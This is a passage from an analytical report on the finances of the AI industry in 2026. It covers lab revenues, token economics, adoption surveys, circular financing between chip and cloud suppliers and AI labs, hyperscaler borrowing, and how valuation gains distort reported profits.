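Anthropic spent $8.945 billion, or 55 per cent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). (Kahn's article gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing alone, which presumably includes other research costs.) Computing and infrastructure spending fell from 251 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 per cent in the third. This spending covers training future models as well as serving current customers,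 so its share of revenue can't show whether Anthropic makes money on each token it sells.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI told investors and reporters much less. In September 2026, according to Axios, it was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue, a weaker claim than having reached that run-rate, up from $13.07 billion earned in 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion that month, so $40 billion would be about $33 a year for each of them. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so user numbers are a poor guide to revenue.

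Microsoft's AI revenue combines several layers of the industry. In April 2026 the company reported an annual AI revenue run-rate of $37 billion, up 123 per cent in a year. In January it had reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs. Microsoft 365 itself had about 450 million paid business seats. At the list price of $30 a month, 15 million Copilot seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, but large customers usually negotiate discounts.

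Most of the $37 billion must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly Azure. Some of Azure's AI customers are labs and software firms with customers of their own, so adding Microsoft's figure to the labs' revenue would count some spending twice. Copilot seats are closer to final demand, but an employer may buy a seat for someone who rarely uses it, so renewals would be more informative than the number of seats sold.

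### What a token count includes

AI companies often publish the total number of tokens their models process. These totals combine paid usage, free usage and usage by the company's own staff and products. They may also include hidden reasoning that a model generates before it answers.

Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, raise the token count most. Suppose an agent fixes a software bug in 20 steps. At each step it rereads 50,000 tokens of code and notes and writes 1,000, of which 750 are hidden reasoning. The task takes 1.02 million tokens, and the user sees 5,000 of them.

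Sacra lists Anthropic's prices for three models. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Anthropic charges less for cached text, which a model has recently read and stored. The second row assumes 95 per cent of the tokens read are cached and cost a tenth of the usual price.

| Who runs the task | Tokens | Revenue |
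|---|---|---|
| A free user, or the lab's own engineer | 1.02 million | $0 |
| A customer using Sonnet, with caching | 1.02 million | $0.49 |
| A customer using Sonnet, without caching | 1.02 million | $2.20 |
| A customer using Opus, without caching | 1.02 million | $4.40 |
| A customer using Fable, without caching | 1.02 million | $11.00 |

A short chatbot exchange with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.006 on Sonnet. A customer who replaced one such exchange with one bug fix with caching would use about 1,000 times as many tokens but pay only about 80 times as much. Subscriptions further weaken the link between tokens and revenue, because subscribers pay the same fee however much of their allowance they use.

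Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 agents in one of its own projects had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. Those tokens would have cost a customer between $2,100 and $10,500 at Fable's list prices, but they generated no revenue because the use was internal.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, ranks models by tokens processed. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth, although Anthropic's total revenue was much higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively. OpenRouter cautions that token volume isn't the same as requests, users or spending. Its ranking also leaves out usage by large companies that buy directly from a lab.

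Token counts are more useful for judging how heavily chips are used, because hidden reasoning and free use occupy a chip just as paid use does. But a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and cached text takes very little.

### When the price of a capability falls 13-fold

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tests. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

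Suppose customers pay $1 each for a million tasks, and the price then falls 13-fold to 7.7 cents.

| Growth in number of tasks over the year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $77,000 |
| 5-fold | $385,000 |
| 13-fold | $1,000,000 |
| 160-fold | $12.3 million |

Use has to grow 13-fold, or about 24 per cent every month, to keep revenue level. If use grows only fivefold, revenue falls by 62 per cent. The last row shows how much use would have to grow for revenue to rise about twelvefold, as Anthropic's did in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

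Anthropic's customers probably didn't do 160 times as many tasks, because most of them move to a newer model that costs about as much per token and does harder work, rather than keep buying last year's capability at this year's price. Price cuts and discounts took $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which amounts to a 3.4 per cent fall in price. Four such quarters would lower prices by 13 per cent, far less than a 13-fold fall.

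| Price used to deflate Anthropic's third quarter | Change in price over the quarter | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 47% |
| Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts | –3.4% | 52% |
| Epoch AI's rate for a fixed capability | –47% | 179% |

The second row better shows what customers bought at the prices they faced. The third row is closer to the quality-adjusted indexes for chips and has the same weaknesses. For example, a model that scores higher on a science test may not do more useful work for the customer.

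The labs could lose customers who decide a cheap model is good enough. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download and modify. If enough software firms did the same, token use could keep growing rapidly while the labs' revenue fell. So far, at least at Anthropic, the revenue gained from harder tasks has outweighed the revenue lost to cheaper models.

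### Adoption surveys and the questions they ask

Survey estimates of AI use in the United States in late 2026 range from 16 to 53 per cent, mostly because the surveys ask different questions.

| Survey | Who or what it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
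| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

The Census Bureau's figure comes from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), which reports a share above 60 per cent for computing and publishing firms. Gallup's figures are from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and McKinsey's are from *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

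It can be true both that a quarter of businesses use AI and that half of employees do, because the first figure counts a shop with five workers the same as a bank with 50,000. Suppose there are 90 firms with five employees each and ten with 200 each. If all ten large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, then 25 per cent of firms use it, and those firms employ 85 per cent of the workers. If 60 per cent of the workers at those firms use AI at least occasionally, and no one at the other firms does, then 51 per cent of all employees use it.

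The surveys also cover different periods. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, whereas Gallup's 53 per cent includes an employee who tried a chatbot twice in March. In late 2025 the bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so a comparison across that date overstates the growth. Employees may also use free tools that their employer hasn't bought or doesn't know about, and this use counts towards Gallup's figure but not towards anyone's revenue.

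McKinsey asked about results rather than use, and its figure of 37 per cent was unchanged from the year before, while spending on AI multiplied. Either the same companies are spending far more, or many of the newer buyers can't yet see a benefit in their profits. The Bain survey in which "the value didn't arrive" had a similar result. Executives are guessing when they attribute profit to one tool, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the lack of growth during a spending boom is a reason to doubt that all the spending will last.

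None of these surveys measures how much each user buys. Adoption at work has been rising gradually, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, mostly from customers it already had. A programmer who goes from asking a chatbot one question a day to running agents all afternoon counts as a daily user in both cases. Surveys are therefore a good way to judge how many potential customers remain, but not to predict next year's revenue.

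### Computing that hyperscalers use themselves

Some final demand is never recorded as AI revenue. Klein notes that, of the six biggest spenders on data centres, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell computing to others, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also build for their own AI labs. When Google answers a search with Gemini, the user pays nothing, and Google records the money it earns from advertisers as advertising revenue.

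S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives examples from Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft of returns from AI that may not appear in their cloud results. Alphabet uses Gemini in Search and YouTube, and its finance staff use agents to reconcile charges and pay invoices. Its programmers work faster with coding assistants. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use the company's shopping assistant, Rufus, are 60 per cent more likely to complete a purchase.

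The Rufus figure may overstate how much the assistant adds to sales, because people who ask it about a kettle are probably already planning to buy one. To measure the effect, Amazon would have to offer Rufus to a random half of its customers and compare their purchases with those of the other half.

Meta has no big cloud business, but it plans up to $145 billion of capex in 2026, about a fifth of the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Comparing all capex with AI software revenue therefore makes the investment look worse than it is. But a hyperscaler can describe almost any data centre as support for its existing business, and outsiders have no separate revenue figure to check that claim against.

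When capacity is scarce, a company's use of its own chips is rough evidence of demand. If cloud customers are queuing, a company that keeps chips for its own products gives up the rent it could have charged for them. It must expect the internal use to be worth at least that much, or fear losing users to a rival if it holds back. Once capacity is plentiful, the company gives up much less rent, so its internal use is weaker evidence of demand.

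### Why software investment hasn't risen

US software investment has stayed on its old trend during the hardware boom. Klein calls this intriguing but does not explain it. If businesses were rushing to buy AI, one might expect them to invest more in software too.

Part of the answer is that spending on generative AI is still small compared with total software investment. Investment in hardware and data centres is a little under $400 billion a year higher than it would be at its old share of GDP. Exponential View puts all spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. Suppose American businesses paid half of that, and statisticians counted all $55 billion as software investment. If software investment runs at about $800 billion a year, this would raise it by some 7 per cent. That would be noticeable but far less than a doubling, and it would fit an industry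 that builds capacity years before it earns revenue from it.

The way statisticians classify spending probably removes most of that 7 per cent. They count software as investment when a business will use it for more than a year. A business uses up a token at once, and usage fees make up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so most AI spending is a running cost, like electricity. Carpinelli and colleagues' industry-by-industry estimates modestly support this explanation, because they include services sold to other businesses and put technology's contribution to growth higher than the spending-based estimates did.

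Classification also affects software that companies write for themselves. Nobody sells it, so statisticians value it by what it costs to produce, mainly programmers' pay. If a coding assistant lets the same programmers write twice as much, measured investment in current dollars hardly changes.

Businesses may also be buying AI instead of older software, but this substitution looks too small to explain the national figures. Anthropic now sells tools for editing documents, making slides and reviewing contracts, all of which compete with existing products, and substitution may be hurting particular firms. But software investment hasn't fallen below its trend, as it would have if AI were replacing older software on a large scale and most AI spending didn't count as investment. Microsoft's deferred revenue in the segment that sells Office also grew 14.6 per cent in the year to June, which would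 be unlikely if customers were abandoning office software.

So much hardware produces so few software sales partly because hyperscalers use some of it for their own products. Meta can fill a data centre with chips to choose which advertisements people see, and no business buys any software as a result. American data centres also serve foreign customers, whose payments count as US exports. Both facts give less reason to expect software investment to rise along with hardware, though neither would hold software investment down.

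Flat software investment is weak evidence that businesses don't want AI. The explanation with the most direct evidence is classification, since token bills count as running costs rather than investment. The small size of AI revenue relative to the hardware boom matters at least as much. Businesses' running costs are therefore a better place to look for their demand for AI.

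## Separating purchases funded by customers from purchases funded by investors

In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its own customers, and investors covered the difference. Some investors in AI labs also sell them chips and computing. When a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the supplier's products, analysts call it circular financing. The lab gets computing and the supplier records real revenue, but the supplier's own investment funded part of the purchase.

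### Who is funding whom

| Supplier and lab | Support | Status | What the lab buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.0 billion investment | $11.9 billion paid by June 2026 | Azure computing |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion of shares | Announced February 2026 | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Guarantee of up to $105 billion on leases | Nothing paid by October 2026 | Sites for 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
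| Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $10 billion of shares | Announced November 2025 | Nvidia systems, through Microsoft's cloud |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $8 billion, then up to $25 billion more | First $8 billion paid; the rest announced April 2026, mostly conditional | Amazon's cloud and chips |
| Google, Anthropic | Up to $40 billion | Announced April 2026, mostly conditional | Google's cloud and TPUs |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | $42 billion loan | Reported autumn 2026 | Equipment, including Broadcom's chips |
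| AMD, OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI earns them in stages | Up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips |

The first row comes from Microsoft's annual report, and the 10 gigawatts from Nvidia's November 2025 results. The source for the Broadcom loan is ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian summary of a trade-press report. The companies may have since paid some of the sums the table lists as announced.

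Announced investments can also shrink. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. The two companies later settled on $30 billion. Counting the first figure as funding would have overstated Nvidia's investment more than threefold.

Instead of cash, AMD gives OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants as it buys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price passes set targets. At $200 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth about $32 billion, which OpenAI could raise by selling them. The warrants work as a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for. US accounting rules require AMD to deduct this discount from revenue, using the warrants' value when it granted them. If the share price then doubles, OpenAI's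 discount roughly doubles, but AMD's reported revenue stays the same.

### Nvidia's promises to its customers

Nvidia supports its partners mostly through guarantees, which it pays only if a partner defaults and other conditions hold. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the most Nvidia could have to pay rose by $9.5 billion in a quarter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) attributes up to $105 billion of that maximum to a campus in Ohio, where the developer SB Energy will lease data centres to OpenAI. If the $105 billion cap stayed the same over the quarter, Nvidia's guarantees for other partners rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

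Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes the terms of the Ohio leases and Nvidia's guarantees. The leases run for 20 years, and with limited exceptions the buildings may house only Nvidia equipment. The guarantees take effect in phases, with the first expected in the financial year ending in January 2029, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia thinks each generation of its equipment at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, the guarantee covers data-centre, power and transmission costs, so the chips still need separate funding.

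Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia offers some smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, a guaranteed minimum payment. Peddie adds that under some agreements Nvidia earns revenue on the initial sale and then takes a share of what the cloud company charges outside customers.

Nvidia also rents computing from cloud companies, some of which buy its chips. Boardroom Alpha shows that these multi-year agreements had grown from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion by October 2025, and Peddie puts them at $29 billion for July 2026. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips and Nvidia agrees to rent back $40 million of computing. Nvidia's researchers may well need the computing, but that $40 million isn't evidence of demand from anyone else.

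These promises roughly account for the $150 billion gap between the two totals given earlier for Nvidia's commitments, $540 billion and $390 billion. Guarantees of $118 billion and cloud agreements of about $29 billion add up to about $147 billion.

Nvidia's direct cash investments are too small to explain why its sales have doubled. In the year to January 2026, it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, while its revenue was about $216 billion. Even if the recipients had spent every dollar on Nvidia's chips, that money would have accounted for only 8 per cent of sales. The $40 billion announced for OpenAI and Anthropic would be about 9 per cent of this year's expected revenue.

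Guarantees and minimum payments are harder to dismiss, because they may support purchases far larger than any cash that Nvidia provides. Sales have also grown fastest among buyers other than hyperscalers, the group that contains most of the supported customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that data-centre revenue from this group rose 195 per cent in a year, to $47.5 billion. The increase made up about 56 per cent of the growth in data-centre revenue. However, the group also includes governments and ordinary companies that need no help, and Nvidia doesn't say how much of the growth came from each type of customer.

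### Netting the payments

To find out how much of a supplier's revenue depends on its own money, and how much on investors generally:

1. List the payments between the supplier and the lab over one period. Count cash, and keep promises and guarantees in a separate list.
2. Subtract the supplier's new investment from the lab's purchases.
3. Compare what the lab received from its own customers with everything it spent.

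Suppose a lab buys $100 million of computing from a cloud company and spends $40 million on staff and other costs. Its customers pay it $60 million, the cloud company invests $30 million, and outside investors put in $50 million. The cloud company receives $70 million from the lab after subtracting its investment.

The third step gives a range rather than a single answer, because nobody can say which dollar paid for what. The upper limit for customer-funded purchases assumes that all of the customers' money goes to computing, and the lower limit assumes that it pays the staff first.

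| Who paid the $100 million computing bill | Customers' money goes on computing first | All money shared in proportion | Customers' money goes on staff first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $60 million | $43 million | $20 million |
| The cloud company | $15 million | $21 million | $30 million |
| Outside investors | $25 million | $36 million | $50 million |

The proportional column gives the best single estimate for most purposes. Without investors' money, the lab would have $60 million to cover $140 million of costs, and it could hardly keep all its servers by not paying its staff.

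Netting two companies at a time misses longer loops. If Nvidia invests in a lab that rents from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips, neither the lab's account with Microsoft nor Microsoft's account with Nvidia looks circular. Analysts can account for these loops by treating all the suppliers as one group and subtracting their total investment in labs from the labs' total purchases from them.

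The result also doesn't measure how much computing the lab used. The cloud company in the example delivered $100 million of computing, and the chips were as busy as they would have been if customers had paid for all of it.

### Microsoft's $24.1 billion from OpenAI

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so accounting rules require it to disclose their dealings. In the year to June 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI. That includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, which MZ thinks probably come to a few billion dollars. Those payments are a share of OpenAI's sales, not purchases of computing.

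OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion at the end of the year. Microsoft doesn't give the amount owed at the start, but it can't have been less than zero, so OpenAI paid at least $18.1 billion in cash.

Microsoft has invested $11.9 billion over the whole partnership, about half of that one year's revenue. It had paid $11.6 billion of this by September 2025, which leaves only about $0.3 billion for the last nine months of the financial year. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* describes part of the revenue as financed by the seller itself. That was fair for the early years, but by 2026 Microsoft was supplying almost none of the money.

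OpenAI's customers weren't supplying most of the money either. The leaked accounts for calendar 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and MZ cites reports that $17.2 billion went to Microsoft. Revenue from customers could have covered at most 76 per cent of the Microsoft bill. If OpenAI used that revenue to pay its other costs first, it covered none of the bill. If OpenAI spread the revenue evenly across all its costs, it covered 38 per cent, or perhaps a little more, since some of the $34 billion probably wasn't a cash cost.

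If the same proportion held in the year to June 2026, customers paid for about $9 billion of Microsoft's $24.1 billion and investors for about $15 billion. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in 2026, so customers may have paid a larger share, but investors probably still paid a large part. The biggest outside backers include SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which has spent $54.6 billion on its stake in OpenAI, according to Second Order by TKN. Nvidia's money may also have paid for some of the computing, in which case part of it returned to Nvidia through the longer loop as chip sales.

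### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue and growth

Newsquawk also says that OpenAI accounts for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI sales. This figure is consistent with much lower percentages because those have different denominators.

| $24.1 billion as a share of | Revenue, year to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI business | about $34 billion | 70% |
| Azure | over $100 billion | under 24% |
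| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment | $137.8 billion | 17% |
| All of Microsoft's cloud products | about $215 billion | 11% |
| The whole company | $331.8 billion | 7% |

Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* gives the Azure figure. Microsoft doesn't publish annual AI revenue. But if that revenue grew all year at the rate Microsoft reported in April with its $37 billion run-rate, the four quarters add up to about $34 billion, which reproduces the 70 per cent.

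Estimates of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's cloud growth range from 20 to 69 per cent. MZ traced the highest figure to a calculation for calendar 2025 that divided the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft that year by the $24.8 billion increase in Intelligent Cloud revenue.

The division compares a whole year's bill with a change from one year to the next. Suppose a tenant pays $90 in rent one year and $100 the next, while the landlord's total rent rises by $20. The tenant's extra $10 is half of the increase. Under the method behind the 69 per cent, the tenant's full $100 would be divided by $20, and the tenant's share of the increase would be 500 per cent.

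OpenAI's share of Intelligent Cloud's growth depends on the increase in its payments, not their total, but Microsoft has never published the figure for the earlier year. MZ estimates that OpenAI paid between $6 billion and $13 billion in calendar 2024, so its payments rose by between $4.2 billion and $11.2 billion, or 17 to 45 per cent of the segment's growth. The claim that Intelligent Cloud grew only 8 per cent without OpenAI comes from subtracting OpenAI's payments from the later year only, and subtracting them from both years gives 15 to 25 per cent.

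For the year to June 2026, the $24.1 billion is certain and only the base is an estimate.

| OpenAI's payments in the year to June 2025 (MZ's estimate) | Increase | Share of growth in all Microsoft cloud products (about $46 billion) | Share of growth in Intelligent Cloud ($31.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $9.1 billion | 20% | 29% |
| $10 billion | $14.1 billion | 31% | 45% |

MZ's own range ends at 46 per cent, presumably because it uses a slightly different denominator. OpenAI was probably Microsoft's largest single source of cloud growth, but even at the top of the range, most of the growth came from other customers.

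Google may depend more on labs. The bank UBS estimates that labs provide 27 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026, and MZ concludes from this that they supplied 40 to 53 per cent of its growth over the past year. Google publishes no figures that would confirm either number.

### Hyperscalers' cash flow and borrowing

The same test works one layer down. A hyperscaler's outside customers are funding its capex if cash from operations covers it.

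| Company and period | Cash from operations | Cash capex | Capex as a share of cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $182.9 billion | $115.9 billion | 63% |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 125% |
| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | $42.4 billion | $51.4 billion | 121% |

Alphabet's row covers a single quarter, which the timing of a tax payment could distort. Microsoft's position is the strongest, but its ratio was 47 per cent a year earlier. After capex it had $67 billion left, of which it spent $48.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It spent another $19.9 billion on other investments, largely to help finance component purchases, so its cash and short-term investments fell over the year.

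In October and November 2026, all the large hyperscalers turned to outside investors.

| Company | What it announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Credit of up to about $80 billion for equipment | Available from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $35 billion of shares | Launched in October, with a $60 billion programme planned to follow |
| Microsoft | $25 billion of bonds at 4.85 to 6.35 per cent | Sale due to close on 4 November |
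| Oracle | $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes | Announced |
| Alphabet | €6 billion ($6.7 billion) of bonds at 3.7 to 5.25 per cent | Announced |

The bond, note and share sales of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Meta come to about $87 billion. Meta's figures are from Second Order by TKN. ServerNews puts the other four companies' plans at more than $131 billion and describes them all as borrowing in its headline, but $80 billion of that total is the most Amazon could draw over almost two years, and $10 billion is Oracle's shares.

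Bonds are also a small part of what these companies owe. In June 2026, Microsoft had $46 billion of long-term debt to repay and $443.5 billion of lease payments to make, including interest and leases that hadn't started. ServerNews reports that the debts of five hyperscalers total $1.64 trillion, well above what appears in their accounts, so the total presumably includes leases of this kind.

A hyperscaler that borrows depends less on outside funding than a lab financed by investors. Without new loans or share sales, Amazon would have to cut capex by a fifth to cover it from operating cash flow. Alphabet would have to cut its capex by about 18 per cent, and Microsoft could keep building if it bought back fewer shares. OpenAI would have had to cut its 2025 costs by more than 60 per cent.

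Some of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow comes from AI labs, and so indirectly from investors. This makes little difference for Microsoft, whose operating cash flow without any payments from OpenAI would have been about $165 billion, still well above its capex. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are weaker borrowers and may have to stop buying chips long before Microsoft does. ServerNews reports that the yield on CoreWeave bonds issued at 9.67 per cent had risen to 15 per cent.

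### What happens if the funding stops?

Critics of circular financing argue that the demand would disappear along with the funding. OpenAI's 2025 accounts support this argument, since its customers paid for well under half of its costs. Supplier money may also lead to more purchases than subtracting it from sales would suggest. If Nvidia invests $10 million in a neocloud, banks may lend the neocloud another $40 million, allowing it to buy $50 million of chips. Nvidia would have supplied a fifth of the money, but the neocloud might have bought no chips without it.

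Nvidia's executives give two main defences. In Fortune (2025), Jensen Huang said the investments help ensure that Nvidia's chips run all the leading AI models. If so, Nvidia is using much of the money to win business that would otherwise have gone to AMD or to Google's TPUs, which affects its market share more than total demand. Colette Kress argued in August 2026 that the risk is limited because Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so Nvidia can sell them to somebody else if one lab scales back its plans.

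Kress's argument is convincing for a single lab during a shortage, when other customers are waiting, but much less so if investors lose confidence in all the labs at once. According to EconoTimes, Kress expected labs to contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, up from about 15 per cent of data-centre revenue in 2026. The remaining customers would have to buy a third more to replace the labs' purchases, and many neoclouds rely on the same investors as the labs.

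Defenders also point out that outsiders carry most of the risk. SoftBank's shareholders would bear a large part of any loss on OpenAI, and in August Nvidia announced a partnership with six Wall Street firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aims to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. This protects the suppliers' balance sheets but doesn't make the purchases more likely to continue. The Ohio guarantee also moves risk back to Nvidia. Its full $118 billion of exposure equals about four and a half months of operating profit at the rate Nvidia reported for the October quarter. Nvidia could afford that today, but an OpenAI default would probably come when Nvidia's own sales were falling.

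The best argument that investor-funded purchases reflect real demand is that customers' payments may grow fast enough to replace investors' money. Anthropic's customers already pay enough to cover its running costs. But Anthropic must pay suppliers $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is 87 per cent of its October revenue run-rate, so it will need to keep growing quickly or raise more capital.

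| Evidence | Would support the critics | Would support the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A lab raises less money than it wanted | It gives up chips, which stand idle or rent for much less | Other customers take the chips at similar rents |
| Labs' cash from operations | Losses grow along with sales | It turns positive while spending on computing keeps rising |
| Suppliers' investment as a share of labs' purchases | It rises | It falls |
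| Nvidia's guarantees | Nvidia has to pay OpenAI's landlord | The exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent |

Nvidia has paid nothing under the guarantees, but the first phase in Ohio isn't due to take effect until 2028 or early 2029, so they won't provide a test soon. The test in the first row may come earlier, because ServerNews reports that OpenAI has already scaled back its fundraising. H100 rents were still rising in late November, so if OpenAI has given up any capacity, other customers seem to have wanted it.

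## Removing valuation changes from profits, funding totals and market indices

When investors pay more for shares in an AI lab, the higher price soon appears in other companies' profits, funding statistics and stock-market indices, even though nobody has bought an extra chip or token. Alphabet gained about $127 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from changes in the value of its stakes in other companies, mainly SpaceX and Anthropic, while its own businesses were earning about $40 billion a quarter.

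### Gains on stakes in AI companies

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income also includes interest, tax, and gains and losses on investments. Under US rules, a company usually revalues the listed shares it holds every quarter at the market price. It can leave a small stake in a private company at its old value until that company sells similar shares at a new price, then write the stake up or down.

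In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion because of Anthropic's funding rounds, according to Amazon's accounts as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is more than the total revenue of its cloud business in the following quarter, which was $46.0 billion. Microsoft instead records a share of OpenAI's losses, so the hyperscalers' net incomes aren't comparable.

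Alphabet's results show how far the two measures of profit can diverge.

| Alphabet | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue, change on a year earlier | +63% | +103% |
| Operating income, change on a year earlier | +30% | +30% |
| Gain or loss on stakes during the quarter | $36.9 billion gain | $8.7 billion loss |
| Net income, change on a year earlier | +81% | –24% |

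Kaohoon International's *Alphabet’s 1Q26 Revenue Surges as Cloud and AI Lead Growth* reports the first-quarter gain, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports a gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter. Net income fell in the third quarter, when cloud sales grew fastest. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* attributes the loss mainly to SpaceX shares, so it had little to do with Google's customers.

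Removing a valuation gain from only one of the two years compared distorts profit growth. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that the $8.7 billion loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax. At the same tax rate, the first-quarter gain added about $28.5 billion. Without that gain, net income would have been $34.1 billion, slightly less than the $34.6 billion of a year earlier. This apparent lack of growth is misleading because the year-earlier figure must also include large gains, as it was higher than that quarter's operating income of about $30.5 billion. Comparing operating income avoids the problem because it excludes such gains in both years.

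But operating income also includes one-off items. Amazon's rose 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while its net income fell 2.4 per cent. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) attributes the fall to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025. Special charges of $4.3 billion, for a legal settlement and redundancies, reduced operating income in that 2025 quarter. Without them, operating income grew about 29 per cent. The cloud division's revenue, which rose 39 per cent, is a closer measure of AI demand.

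### Nvidia's 22 per cent and 9 per cent

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion, up 22 per cent from the previous quarter, and net income of $65.3 billion, up only 9 per cent. Net income alone would therefore understate the growth in operating income.

Nvidia's net income was 94 per cent of its operating income in the July quarter and 84 per cent in the October quarter. If the July ratio had also been 84 per cent, net income that quarter would have been about $6 billion lower, and it would then have grown by 22 per cent from July to October, as operating income did. July was therefore probably the unusual quarter. The most likely cause is gains on investments, because Nvidia held about $101 billion of shares in other companies, and a 7 per cent rise in their value would have been enough to explain the difference. Over the full year, the two measures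 grew at similar rates, with operating income up 115 per cent and net income up 105 per cent.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

When a lab's value rises, its owners gain, but the lab itself can record a loss. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the difference to convertible notes, which also caused most of the third-quarter loss. Other non-operating items account for the remaining $7.6 billion or so.

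Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion through notes that the holders can exchange for 1 per cent of its shares. If the lab's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the notes are worth about $3 billion and the lab records a $2 billion loss, although it pays out no cash. When the holders convert, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company, which is a real cost to them.

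OpenAI's accounts have the same pattern, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but with a much larger loss left over.

| | Operating loss | Net loss | Part of net loss from outside operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion | 99% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $60.4 billion | 65% |

In that half-year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, while OpenAI was spending far more than its customers paid. A comparison of net losses would wrongly suggest that Anthropic was in worse trouble.

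Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's notes had effectively been converted already. Once the holders formally convert them, the charges stop, and Anthropic's net result could improve by tens of billions of dollars even if it gains no new customers.

### What a funding total adds up

The AI Index, which Wang and Chen cite, puts private investment in US AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025. Three rounds in early 2026 totaled $217 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May.

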